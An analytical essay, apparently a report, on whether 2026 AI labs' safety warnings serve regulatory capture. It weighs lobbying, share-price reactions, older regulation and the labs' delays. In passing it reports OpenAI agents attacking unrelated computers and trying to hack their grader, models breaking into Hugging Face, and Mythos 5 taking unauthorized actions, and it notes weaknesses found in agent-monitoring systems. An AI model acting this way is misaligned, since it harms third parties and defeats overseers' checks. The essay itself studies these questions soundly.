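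Brockman's donations don't fit well with the accusation that leading labs want rules to keep out start-ups. If state safety laws protected OpenAI from small competitors, its president and investors in those competitors were both paying to remove that protection. The donations make more sense if Brockman thought the laws would burden OpenAI more than any other company, or slow the whole industry down. The groups he donated to said they wanted a single national standard, which could in principle favour large labs. But they campaigned to override state laws before Congress had agreed on a replacement, which would have left a period with few rules of any kind.

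### Mostly against binding rules

Until the middle of 2026, most of the recorded pressure from AI companies and their investors was against binding rules or in favour of milder ones. The interviews, the news articles, the larger campaign fund and the changes that companies sought to bills, including Anthropic's proposed changes to SB 1047, all fit this pattern. This is regulatory capture in the sense of an industry weakening its own oversight, but not the kind that Ng, LeCun and Sacks described.

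However, the record can miss a company's attempts to exclude its rivals. Opposition to a bill is public and easy to count, but a company might ask for one technical definition or one higher threshold in a private meeting. The interviewees did mention companies trying to change compute thresholds in Europe, but those companies wanted to raise them so that the law would cover fewer models.

Since then, the largest labs have split from the rest of the industry over regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic now both ask for mandatory federal rules, while Andreessen Horowitz's founders fund opponents of such rules and Sacks still calls the labs' requests a bid for protection. The Hugging Face break-in gave OpenAI reason both to fear its own models and to repair its reputation, and its public statements are consistent with either motive. If OpenAI is serious, its lobbyists will ask Congress for duties as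 strict as those in Lehane's September statement, including the ones that would burden the company most.

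## Market reactions and rules in other industries: who gained

If investors expect safety rules to protect a lab, its shares should rise and its rivals' shares should fall when such rules become more likely. Two trading days in autumn 2026 give a rough test. Older rules on data protection, tobacco and air travel show how companies fared over several years.

### How an event study works

Economists use event studies to estimate how much a piece of news changed a company's value. An event study has four steps.

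1. Find out when investors first learned the news.
2. Use earlier prices, usually several months of them, to estimate how the share normally moves with the market: normal change = a + b × change in the market.
3. Subtract the normal change from the actual change on the day of the news. The remainder is the "abnormal return".
4. Compare the abnormal return with the share's usual daily variation, to see whether it could easily be chance.

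If chip shares usually move twice as much as the market, they should fall by 1.2% when the market falls by 0.6%. If they fall by 6% instead, the abnormal return is the difference, −4.8 percentage points. That would be hard to attribute to chance if the daily abnormal return is typically 1.5 points in either direction.

The method works only if the news is a surprise and nothing else important happens at the same time. It measures a change in expectations, which can be much smaller than the effect of the rule itself. If a law would add $50 billion to a company's value and an announcement raises the chance of that law from 10% to 15%, its value should rise by only $2.5 billion.

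### 14 September: the call for pacing

Dario Amodei called for slower AI development on Saturday 12 September, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him before markets reopened. On Monday an index of American chip shares dropped 6% in early trading, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*. Meta and Amazon each lost a little over 1.4%. SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell by as much as 13.2%.

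The Nasdaq-100 was down 1.7% early in the day but closed only 0.64% lower, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cybersecurity stocks surge Monday as chip names take a beating* (2026). Shares in the security companies Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks rose 16.8% and 13.3%, while those of Coherent, which makes optical parts for data centres, fell 12.5%.

Chipmakers had an obvious reason to fall that day, since labs that train fewer models need fewer chips. Makers of chipmaking equipment, whose orders depend on chipmakers expanding, did worse than Nvidia. Cybersecurity companies were the clearest winners, probably because Amodei had warned that AI agents might soon be able to take over the internet.

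The reaction of the labs' own investors would be more useful, but OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet listed. The closest listed substitutes are SoftBank and Musk's SpaceX, which owns a lab. SpaceX fell 2.5%. If investors had expected pacing to raise the labs' profits as a cartel would, both stocks should have risen.

They are poor substitutes, though. Altman had just said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, so SoftBank would have to wait longer to sell its stake at a public price. SoftBank also owns most of the chip designer Arm, which lost 9.3% in New York. Mint reported that investors were also expecting the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. Investors already had these expectations before Monday, so they explain a nervous market better than they explain the sudden drop in chip shares.

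Many investors also doubted that a slowdown would happen. Deutsche Bank found it hard to imagine companies holding back while their rivals pushed ahead. Michael Burry called the warnings "hype and puffery" and a cover for slowing growth. If most investors thought a slowdown unlikely, the fall in prices reflected only a fraction of what an actual slowdown would cost chipmakers.

The investment strategist Billy Leung argued that slower progress would help companies by letting them make money from what they had already built (Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama, 2026, *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact*). The earlier payback calculation supports part of this. If slower progress kept $100 billion of equipment useful for seven years instead of five, the annual revenue needed to pay for it would fall from $44 billion to about $34 billion.

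Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at Swissquote, argued the opposite in The Straits Times' report, saying that the leases, debts and power contracts remain even if revenue grows more slowly than planned. Leung's argument therefore works only if customers keep spending more on models that improve less quickly. If they don't, a lab that has promised to pay for much more computing each year would have trouble doing so.

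### 30 November: Anthropic's own shares

Anthropic's shares were already trading on 30 November, when Amodei published his outline for legislation and announced a delay to the company's next model. They rose $14.57, or 15.9%, to $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

A proposed law is too small an event to explain such a large gain, even though the gain at first appears to fit the accusation of regulatory capture. Three days later, CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* put the company's value at roughly $1.63 trillion and its share price at $122.18, which implies about 13.3 billion shares. The rise on 30 November was therefore worth about $195 billion.

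The proposal had no bill or sponsor in Congress, according to *Anthropic Aktie*. Even if the essay raised the chance of such a law by ten percentage points, the law would have to be worth $1.95 trillion to Anthropic to justify the whole rise in the company's value. The entire company had been worth about $1.2 trillion the previous Friday. If the essay caused only half of the rise, the law would still have to be worth about four-fifths of the company.

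Several other things were pushing the shares up:

- Anthropic was about to join MSCI's share indices at the close of trading that day, which forces index funds to buy, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains.
- AI shares in general were recovering from the November falls. CoreWeave gained almost 9%, according to Reuters' *Wall Street climbs; Alphabet and other AI stocks rebound* (2026).
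- Anthropic published four papers on cryptography. Boursorama's *Les valeurs de cybersécurité s'envolent face aux nouvelles menaces de l'IA* reports that word of an announcement had already leaked.
- The investment bank Baird began covering Anthropic at about the same time, with a target price of $125, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*.

The timing within the day also fits several causes. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* reported that morning that the shares were up more than 3% before the market opened, as the MSCI date approached. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they were up roughly 7% at the open and links the jump to Amodei's announcement. Shortly before four o'clock they stood at $102, so almost a third of the day's gain came in the last minutes of trading.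 Index funds often buy then, but other buyers may have been responsible.

A proper event study of Anthropic is impossible because the shares had traded for only six days and had swung too widely to establish a normal daily move. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) reports the rise on the previous trading day, although no essay came out that day.

Comparing the two dates gives slightly more information.

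| | 14 September | 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| American chip index | −6% in early trading | +3.6% in the afternoon |
| Micron (memory chips) | −6.7% in early trading | +6.7% at the close |
| Amazon | More than −1.4% in early trading | +1.8% at the close |
| SpaceX | −2.5% in early trading | +1.9% in the afternoon |
| Palo Alto Networks (security) | +13.3% at the close | +10.1% at the close |
| Anthropic | Not listed | +15.9% at the close |

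Amodei asked for slower development in both essays, and in November he also asked for a law to enforce it. Chip shares fell after the first essay but rose after the second. Investors may have got used to the idea or thought the law unlikely, or other news may have mattered more. Whatever the reason, they did not treat the November proposal as a serious threat to chip sales, so it would be odd if they thought it was worth almost $200 billion to Anthropic.

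The capture explanation also predicts that rivals lose. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, rose 7.35%, but Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) attributes this to an investment bank's praise for its new Gemini model. Alphabet also owns a large stake in Anthropic, so it gains when Anthropic does. The rivals a licensing law would hurt most, such as young frontier labs and American developers of open-weight models, are mostly private.

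A cleaner test would need a surprise vote or court ruling on one law, on a day without other AI news, and at least several months of share prices for the companies. Until such a test exists, market reactions give little support to either explanation.

### Europe's data-protection law

Rules that have been in force for years give better evidence, because researchers can count the companies that left. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires companies of all sizes to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher.

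Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded which outside vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics, before and after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect. A week afterwards, websites were using 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the European Union. They were more likely to keep the largest vendors, so the vendor market became 17% more concentrated.

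The usual measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of companies' market shares. A market split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% scores 3,000. If the shares become 49%, 29%, 15% and 7%, the score rises by about 17%. In the study, concentration rose mainly because vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained relative share.

But by the end of 2018, overall vendor use and market concentration had returned to roughly where they started. The effect lasted only among advertising vendors, the group that regulators examined most closely. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) followed more than 110,000 websites for a year before the law and six months after it. In that sample, every vendor lost business, but Google lost relatively less and so gained market share in advertising and visitor statistics.

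The effect on apps was larger. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave the store and halved the number of new apps in the following quarters. Using a model of how people choose apps and when developers launch them, they estimated that the law would eventually reduce both app use and apps' benefit to users by about a third.

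That estimate leaves out the value of better privacy, so it cannot show whether the law was worthwhile. The number of apps that left also overstates the immediate loss, because many apps in a large store have hardly any users. The drop in new apps matters more, because nobody can tell in advance which of thousands of small apps will become popular, and a rule that discourages half of them may prevent a few important successes. The law's effect is also hard to separate from other changes in the app store at the time, because the law applied to developers anywhere in the world who served European users.

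Google and other large technology companies lobbied to soften the GDPR before it passed, so a law can favour large companies that did not ask for it. A law's market effects are therefore weak evidence of those companies' motives.

The main American AI safety laws should have a much smaller effect on newcomers than the GDPR did, because their fullest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The European AI Act is closer to the GDPR, since its basic duties for general-purpose models apply regardless of revenue. But exemptions for small developers may not solve a problem found in the study of websites, where sites dropped small vendors partly to reduce their own legal risk. Similarly, a bank that is responsible for what its AI supplier does may choose a large lab with published audits over an exempt start-up.

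### Tobacco and the "Marlboro Monopoly Act"

Critics of AI companies sometimes point to tobacco, where a market leader openly supported regulation. Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States. From the early 2000s it backed proposals to let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate tobacco, and Congress passed such a law in 2009. Philip Morris's main rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the bill, and the bill's critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

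The rivals' argument was plausible. The law limited advertising, which a challenger needs more than a brand smokers already know. It also required the FDA's permission for products introduced after February 2007, while older ones could stay on sale. This favored established brands, as an approval system for AI would favor models already on the market. The law's fees were more even-handed, because companies pay for the FDA's work in proportion to their market share.

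Philip Morris had about 50% of cigarette sales in 2009, 51% in 2014 and 47% in 2023, according to its parent company Altria, so it did not gain a monopoly. Lorillard's share rose from about 12% to about 15% between 2009 and 2014, helped by its menthol brand Newport. Congress had exempted menthol when it banned other cigarette flavours. The first new cigarettes that the FDA allowed under its main approval route, in 2013, were Lorillard's.

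These figures refute the strongest version of the rivals' prediction, but the law could still have helped Philip Morris by keeping its share steady if the company would otherwise have lost customers. Philip Morris had held about half the market for years before the law, so the figures show no clear change in either direction. Reynolds also bought Lorillard in 2015, which reduced the number of large competitors for reasons largely unrelated to the FDA.

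Requiring approval before sale had a clearer effect on e-cigarettes, which the FDA began to regulate in 2016. The FDA rejected applications for hundreds of thousands of flavoured products, many of them from small companies that could not supply the required studies. The first e-cigarette it authorised, in October 2021, belonged to R.J. Reynolds, which had fought the 2009 law that set up the approval system.

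Even then, established companies had to compete with disposable e-cigarettes, mostly from China, that stayed on sale without permission. By 2025, Altria estimated that illegal products made up more than half of American e-cigarette sales. An approval system for AI could fail in a similar way if users could still download Chinese open-weight models.

### Airlines: safety licences without control of entry

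American aviation shows that strict safety rules can coexist with competition, even when a company needs permission before it can start operating. Until 1978 a new airline needed two kinds of approval. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checked whether it could fly safely. The Civil Aeronautics Board, the regulator in Stigler's example, decided whether the public needed another airline. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications from companies wanting to run scheduled domestic services and granted none.

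In 1978 Congress began to remove the board's power over routes and fares but kept the FAA's safety rules. New airlines soon entered the market. Southwest, which had avoided the board by flying only within Texas, expanded across the country, and by 2003 it was carrying more domestic passengers than any other airline. Three established airlines, Braniff, Eastern and Pan Am, went out of business. The rate of fatal accidents continued its long decline.

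The safety rules did cost newcomers money, and sometimes stopped them from flying. In 1996 a ValuJet crash killed 110 people, and the FAA grounded the three-year-old low-cost airline for about three months. But ValuJet had grown to dozens of aircraft under the same rules. Mergers have since left four airlines with most of the American market, which shows that an industry can become concentrated without help from safety regulators.

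Under Amodei's November outline, an AI agency would decide whether a model has adequate safeguards, so its task would be closer to the FAA's than to the board's. But a new airline in 1980 could buy a proven aircraft, hire experienced pilots and follow a manual that other airlines had tested. AI developers have no equally settled way to show that a model is safe. Without clear tests, an agency would have to rely more on its own judgement, and the established labs would have the most staff and data to persuade it.

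## Conduct: who warns, and what the warnings cost them

Conduct is better evidence of whether AI companies believe their own warnings than share prices or older laws, which reveal little about it. Conduct shows whether people with nothing to gain give the same warnings, and whether the labs accept disadvantages that their competitors don't.

### Warnings older than the companies

In a 1951 lecture, the British mathematician Alan Turing said that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 I. J. Good, Turing's wartime codebreaking colleague, described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in a 2003 paper and in his widely read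 2014 book, *Superintelligence*. The warnings began decades before DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021.

So the labs did not invent the fear, and some of their leaders expressed it before they had a lab to protect. Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch. Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, long before Anthropic existed. This is good evidence that both once believed the warnings, but weaker evidence that they still do in 2026, because each now runs a company worth a great deal of money. Their early concern also doesn't show that Turing and Good were right, since neither Turing nor Good had a working system to test.

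### Scientists and surveys

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work that underlies modern AI, both warn that AI could cause human extinction. Both have some ties to the industry, though these are small compared with what a lab's founders own. Hinton left Google in 2023 but had invested in Cohere, a smaller developer. Bengio is a university professor whose safety non-profit has taken money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, rejects the warnings, so the winners' standing in the field is not enough to show who is right.

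Surveys reach many more researchers. For the largest, the research group AI Impacts contacted people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals in late 2023. About 15% replied, or 2,778 people. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 5%. Between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, depending on the question's wording.

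Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. But even if everyone who ignored the survey thought the chance was below 10%, more than 1,000 published researchers still put it at 10% or higher, too many for the fear to be a few executives' sales pitch. The survey is also three years old, and its respondents were judging much weaker systems. A 2025 survey by Severin Field had only 111 respondents, too few to represent the field. Of these, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to seek resources and resist being switched off. Many respondents therefore had opinions about the danger without knowing one of the main arguments for it.

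### Employees who speak out

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Lab employees see unreleased models, which makes their testimony valuable, but signing alongside so many colleagues carries little personal risk. Many of them also own shares in their employers. Slower progress might reduce the value of those shares, while a slowdown that protected the leading labs might increase it.

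Resigning costs more, because people who leave a technology company usually lose the shares they have not yet earned, though they keep the rest. That loss can be large shortly before a stock market listing. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto writes that safety concerns went mainstream after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted on X. He raises the possibility of an orchestrated campaign but offers no evidence for one.

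Many people who warn about AI also attack the labs. Albergotti quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who thinks Anthropic's staff are sincere but calls its mission hypocritical because the company builds what it fears. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety has declared that Anthropic is not a safe lab, and more than a hundred people protested at the company. Bruce Yandle's bootleggers could profit from Baptists who despised them, so hostility alone doesn't refute the comparison with AI labs. But some of these critics want to stop frontier development altogether, and a lab could not profit from that.

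### Money behind the warnings

Critics reply that many outside warnings are not really independent. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reports that Anthropic's allies back organisations that publicise AI's harms. One much-discussed example is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* found two grants to Tarbell, totalling $3.7 million, from Coefficient Giving, the charity formerly called Open Philanthropy. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025 but says donors do not control its reporting.

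Coefficient's main backers are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. They moved a stake in Anthropic into a non-profit in early 2025. Forbes estimated the stake at no more than 0.8% of the company. A 0.8% stake would have been worth over $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. Moskovitz says the shares bring him no personal benefit, and Coefficient's chief executive says they did not go to Coefficient.

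The writer Kevin Bass claims that frightening stories raise Anthropic's value and that the gains pay for more such stories. Protos did not check his claim. The timing counts against it, because Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI risk in 2015, six years before Anthropic existed. Moskovitz's worry about AI more likely led to both the grants and the investment. Even so, groups with such funding are not fully independent sources, so their warnings should not each count as separate confirmation of the danger.

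### Amodei's call and Sacks's reply

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called for slower AI progress for two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up its own development, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, in July, OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their assigned task, then tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

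He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Amodei thought the pause campaigners had wanted in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He believed an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported him. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax", according to *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* in The New Indian Express.

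David Sacks replied the next day. Townhall reprinted his post, which went well beyond telling the labs to slow down if they were frightened. He made four further objections:

- Suspending antitrust law would let the labs form a cartel.
- The labs wanted a system of government approval that would replace their liability for faulty products.
- METR, the evaluator that Amodei named, was not independent of Anthropic, and the labs wanted it to police competitors that were not even at the frontier.
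- Slowing down was not altruistic. A lab whose product caused a serious cyberattack could face huge damages, and customers prefer predictable models.

Sacks added that demanding a favoured set of rules as the price of slowing down would look like blackmail.

His objection about liability does not fit what Amodei has proposed since, because the November outline would leave companies liable for carelessness even if they followed the rules. The objection about motives is stronger, but it weakens the charge of regulatory capture as well as the claim of altruism. If customers and courts already reward caution, a lab has a self-interested reason to slow down that has nothing to do with excluding rivals, and a slowdown is poor evidence of sincerity.

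The American Conservative quotes Amodei as asking for "a narrow waiver" of antitrust law for certain conversations about safety. Labs can exchange accident reports without restricting what customers can buy, but agreeing to improve their models more slowly does restrict it, whatever their reasons. The second of Amodei's steps includes such limits. A public law would be safer than a private agreement, because Congress could set the terms and courts could review them.

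A slowdown might save the labs less than the cartel argument assumes. Anthropic used at least $5.93 billion of computing for training, research and its own use of models in the first half of 2026. At that rate, halving this use would save about $6 billion a year. But Anthropic has promised minimum payments to its largest suppliers, so it would keep the saving only if it could sell the spare capacity to customers or leave some contracts early.

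### How independent METR is

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier labs. It does use large amounts of free access to their models. The ban on donations is stricter than its earlier policy. Barnes, METR's founder, had written that it was open to such donations if they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers.

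The American Conservative claims that Open Philanthropy pays for part of METR's work. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. METR does not name Open Philanthropy or Coefficient among its donors, but its list ends with "many others", so the list doesn't settle the claim. It does name two donors with other indirect ties to Anthropic. Schmidt Sciences is a charity of Eric Schmidt, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor is Jaan Tallinn. Both men invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

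METR's other donors include the Pew and Packard foundations and Britain's AI Security Institute. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from an initiative linked to the TED conferences, and in August 2026 METR reported another $71 million in commitments over six months. With that many supporters, METR probably does not depend on any one Anthropic investor, though it does not publish how much each donor gives.

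Personal ties may matter more than money. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

METR has nevertheless published findings that are awkward for the labs. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents. In October it did the same for OpenAI, with help from another research group.

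CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees got equipment, office space and internal access. They may publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions. Six people is about one for every 880 Anthropic employees. Amodei had promised ongoing access, but the first agreement lasted eight weeks, according to Protos. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative on how fast AI was speeding up research. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that labs are withholding full employee-like access partly to protect their trade secrets.

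Sacks is therefore right that METR is not as independent as an auditor should be, but the evidence doesn't show that Anthropic controls METR's findings. METR's greater weakness is that it has no power of its own. A government could provide that power by choosing the evaluators and guaranteeing their access.

### Whether one lab's pause hands the lead to others

Anthropic's answer to Sacks is that slowing down alone would only let a less careful company take the lead. Two episodes test this.

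In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude and held it back for safety testing. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and reached about 100 million users within two months. Anthropic did not release Claude to the public until March 2023. It probably lost its best chance of leading the consumer market by waiting, and the delay did not keep chatbots from the public. Anthropic later recovered by selling to businesses.

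The second episode is Anthropic's delay of its Mythos model. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that the company had held the model back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. OpenAI gained ground over the summer, but thezvi attributes Anthropic's difficulties partly to problems with models it had released. Anthropic's revenue still grew by almost half in the third quarter. The four-month delay reduced Anthropic's lead but did not threaten its survival.

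Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei puts the gap between leading American labs at a few months and the gap with Chinese labs at six to 12 months. A leader can therefore use its lead to work on safety before anyone overtakes it. Once that time runs out, Amodei's answer becomes much stronger, because even a joint pause by Anthropic and OpenAI would let Google catch up. Sacks overstates how much the two could achieve by themselves.

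The New Indian Express describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute of when coordination between two competitors could help. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the value of winning, the harm from losing control of AI, and whether the prize exists. In some conditions, both prefer to pause but each fears that the other will cheat, a problem that an enforceable agreement solves. In others, the leader pauses while the follower races ahead, and the solution is to convince the follower that a catastrophe would do it serious harm. The newspaper's columnist argues that Amodei assumes the second case applies to China but relies too heavily on restricting its access to chips.

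Any agreement also needs checking. During the Cold War, governments could count missiles by satellite, but a data centre training a model looks the same from outside as one answering questions. That is a reason to want evaluators inside the labs, even if METR is the wrong choice.

Anthropic cannot blame impatient shareholders if it refuses to slow down because, according to thezvi, its founders control a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters.

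### What the labs gave up and what they kept

In 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei then led research, withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model for about nine months because of possible misuse. It released the model after finding no strong evidence of it. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team researching how to control superhuman AI. The following year, OpenAI dissolved the team and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised computing power. Outsiders can see when a company withholds a product, but they usually can't check whether it has delivered resources it promised to its own researchers.

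The record for 2026 is mixed.

| Date | Action | Cost or benefit to the company |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause training if safety measures fall behind | Removes a possible future cost |
| February to June | Anthropic holds back Mythos | Loses part of its lead |
| Summer | OpenAI pauses some training | Two weeks of lost work |
| Summer | Anthropic pauses its riskier training of unreleased models | Several weeks of lost work |
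| 22 September | Anthropic releases Opus 5.5 | New sales |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | New sales |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay to its next model and holds back some releases | At least six weeks' delay, some lost sales |

Firstpost reported the change to Anthropic's pledge. The Next Web contrasted Anthropic's decision to withhold its most powerful model with its release of a version of that model around the time it filed to go public.

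Both summer pauses followed accidents. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI paused some training after its models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic did the same after incidents that included unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in a British government test. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of the affected training had resumed by September. These pauses support Sacks's argument that labs need no permission to pause briefly. They also resemble any manufacturer's response to a dangerous fault.

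Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's call. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* describes the release as an attempt to counter OpenAI's momentum. Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting progress, so the release did not break a promise, but it does show that Anthropic was unwilling to let a competitor release a model without responding.

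### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's October prospectus is a useful check on its public warnings, because a company can face lawsuits over false statements to investors. thezvi finds that the prospectus mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly and treats most control problems as ordinary engineering. In it, Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators but says other forms of pacing require the whole industry to take part.

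In its prospectus, Anthropic presented itself to investors as close to a normal company. This counts against the theory that warnings are advertising for investors, because if frightening claims raised the share price, the prospectus would have been the best place for them. But it also makes Anthropic's candour doubtful, since either the prospectus understates the danger or the essays exaggerate it.

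The conflict is sharpest over recursive self-improvement. In September Amodei wrote that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". Six weeks later, Anthropic told investors that its business could lose to rivals unless it used AI to speed up its own research. A company could sincerely hold both views if it felt trapped in a race, but an investor would still have good reason to expect Anthropic to keep racing.

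Anthropic's position changed again after the prospectus. According to Hindustan Times, Amodei promised on the day the shares began trading in November that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, regardless of business or political pressure.

### What a six-week delay costs

Eleven days later, Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January to improve protection against theft and do more work on the model's behaviour. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees, about 2% of its staff, to safety and security work. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* adds that the company postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of another.

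Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a business risk, which makes the November announcement less newsworthy but more credible.

Anthropic's revenue was running at about $80 billion a year in October, or roughly $9.2 billion every six weeks. The cost of the delay depends on how much the next model would have added to sales.

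| Extra sales from the new model | Cost of six weeks' delay | Cost of a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.9bn | $8bn |
| 30% | $2.8bn | $24bn |

The percentages are guesses. The cost would be higher if customers permanently moved to a rival, and lower if Anthropic used the idle training chips to serve customers, since it had been paying extra for capacity at short notice. On these assumptions, six weeks would cost between 1% and 4% of a year's revenue. Anthropic could afford that, though it would be a real sacrifice.

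Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model to help make later ones more capable. Amodei wants a law that makes everyone wait 60 to 90 days, so the wait Anthropic is accepting on its own is about a sixth to a quarter as long. Safety work is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

### How much a costly act proves

A statement is weak evidence because a cynical company can make it as easily as a sincere one. An act that requires a sacrifice is better evidence if a cynical company would be much less likely to do it. Suppose an observer initially thinks a lab is equally likely to be sincere or cynical, and uses the invented figures below.

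| What the lab does | Chance if sincere | Chance if cynical | Observer's new estimate that it is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a warning | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Delays a model by six weeks | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| Lets a rival overtake it for a year | 30% | 2% | 94% |
| Refuses to let a rival overtake it | 70% | 98% | 42% |

The last row shows why refusing a very costly pause proves little: most sincere labs would refuse as well.

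The estimate for the six-week delay depends on how attractive the delay would be to a cynical company, and it might be attractive for several reasons. Better security protects Anthropic's most valuable trade secrets from competitors as well as spies. A more predictable model is easier to sell to a bank. In November Amodei wrote that many recruits had joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that other companies became much more interested in a practice once candidates cited it as their reason for turning them down. Anthropic can therefore earn back part of what it spends on safety.

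Tech Trenches also notes that each of Anthropic's major warnings in 2026 came close to a product launch or a financing event. This is weak evidence of deliberate timing, because Anthropic released models or took steps towards its listing so often that almost any publication date would have been near one.

Of the stands Anthropic took alone, the most costly was over military use of Claude, not over slowing down. The company refused to let the American military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. A court in California ruled against one such designation in August, but an appeals court upheld another in September. A company that mainly wanted favours from regulators would have had good reason to avoid that fight. This is evidence that Anthropic's leaders will lose business over a principle, though it doesn't show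 that they are right about the danger of AI.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to accept that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for it to slow down. An industry-wide slowdown lets the leader keep a lead that it might lose by slowing down alone. So far, Anthropic has slowed down alone only for periods short enough to stay competitive.
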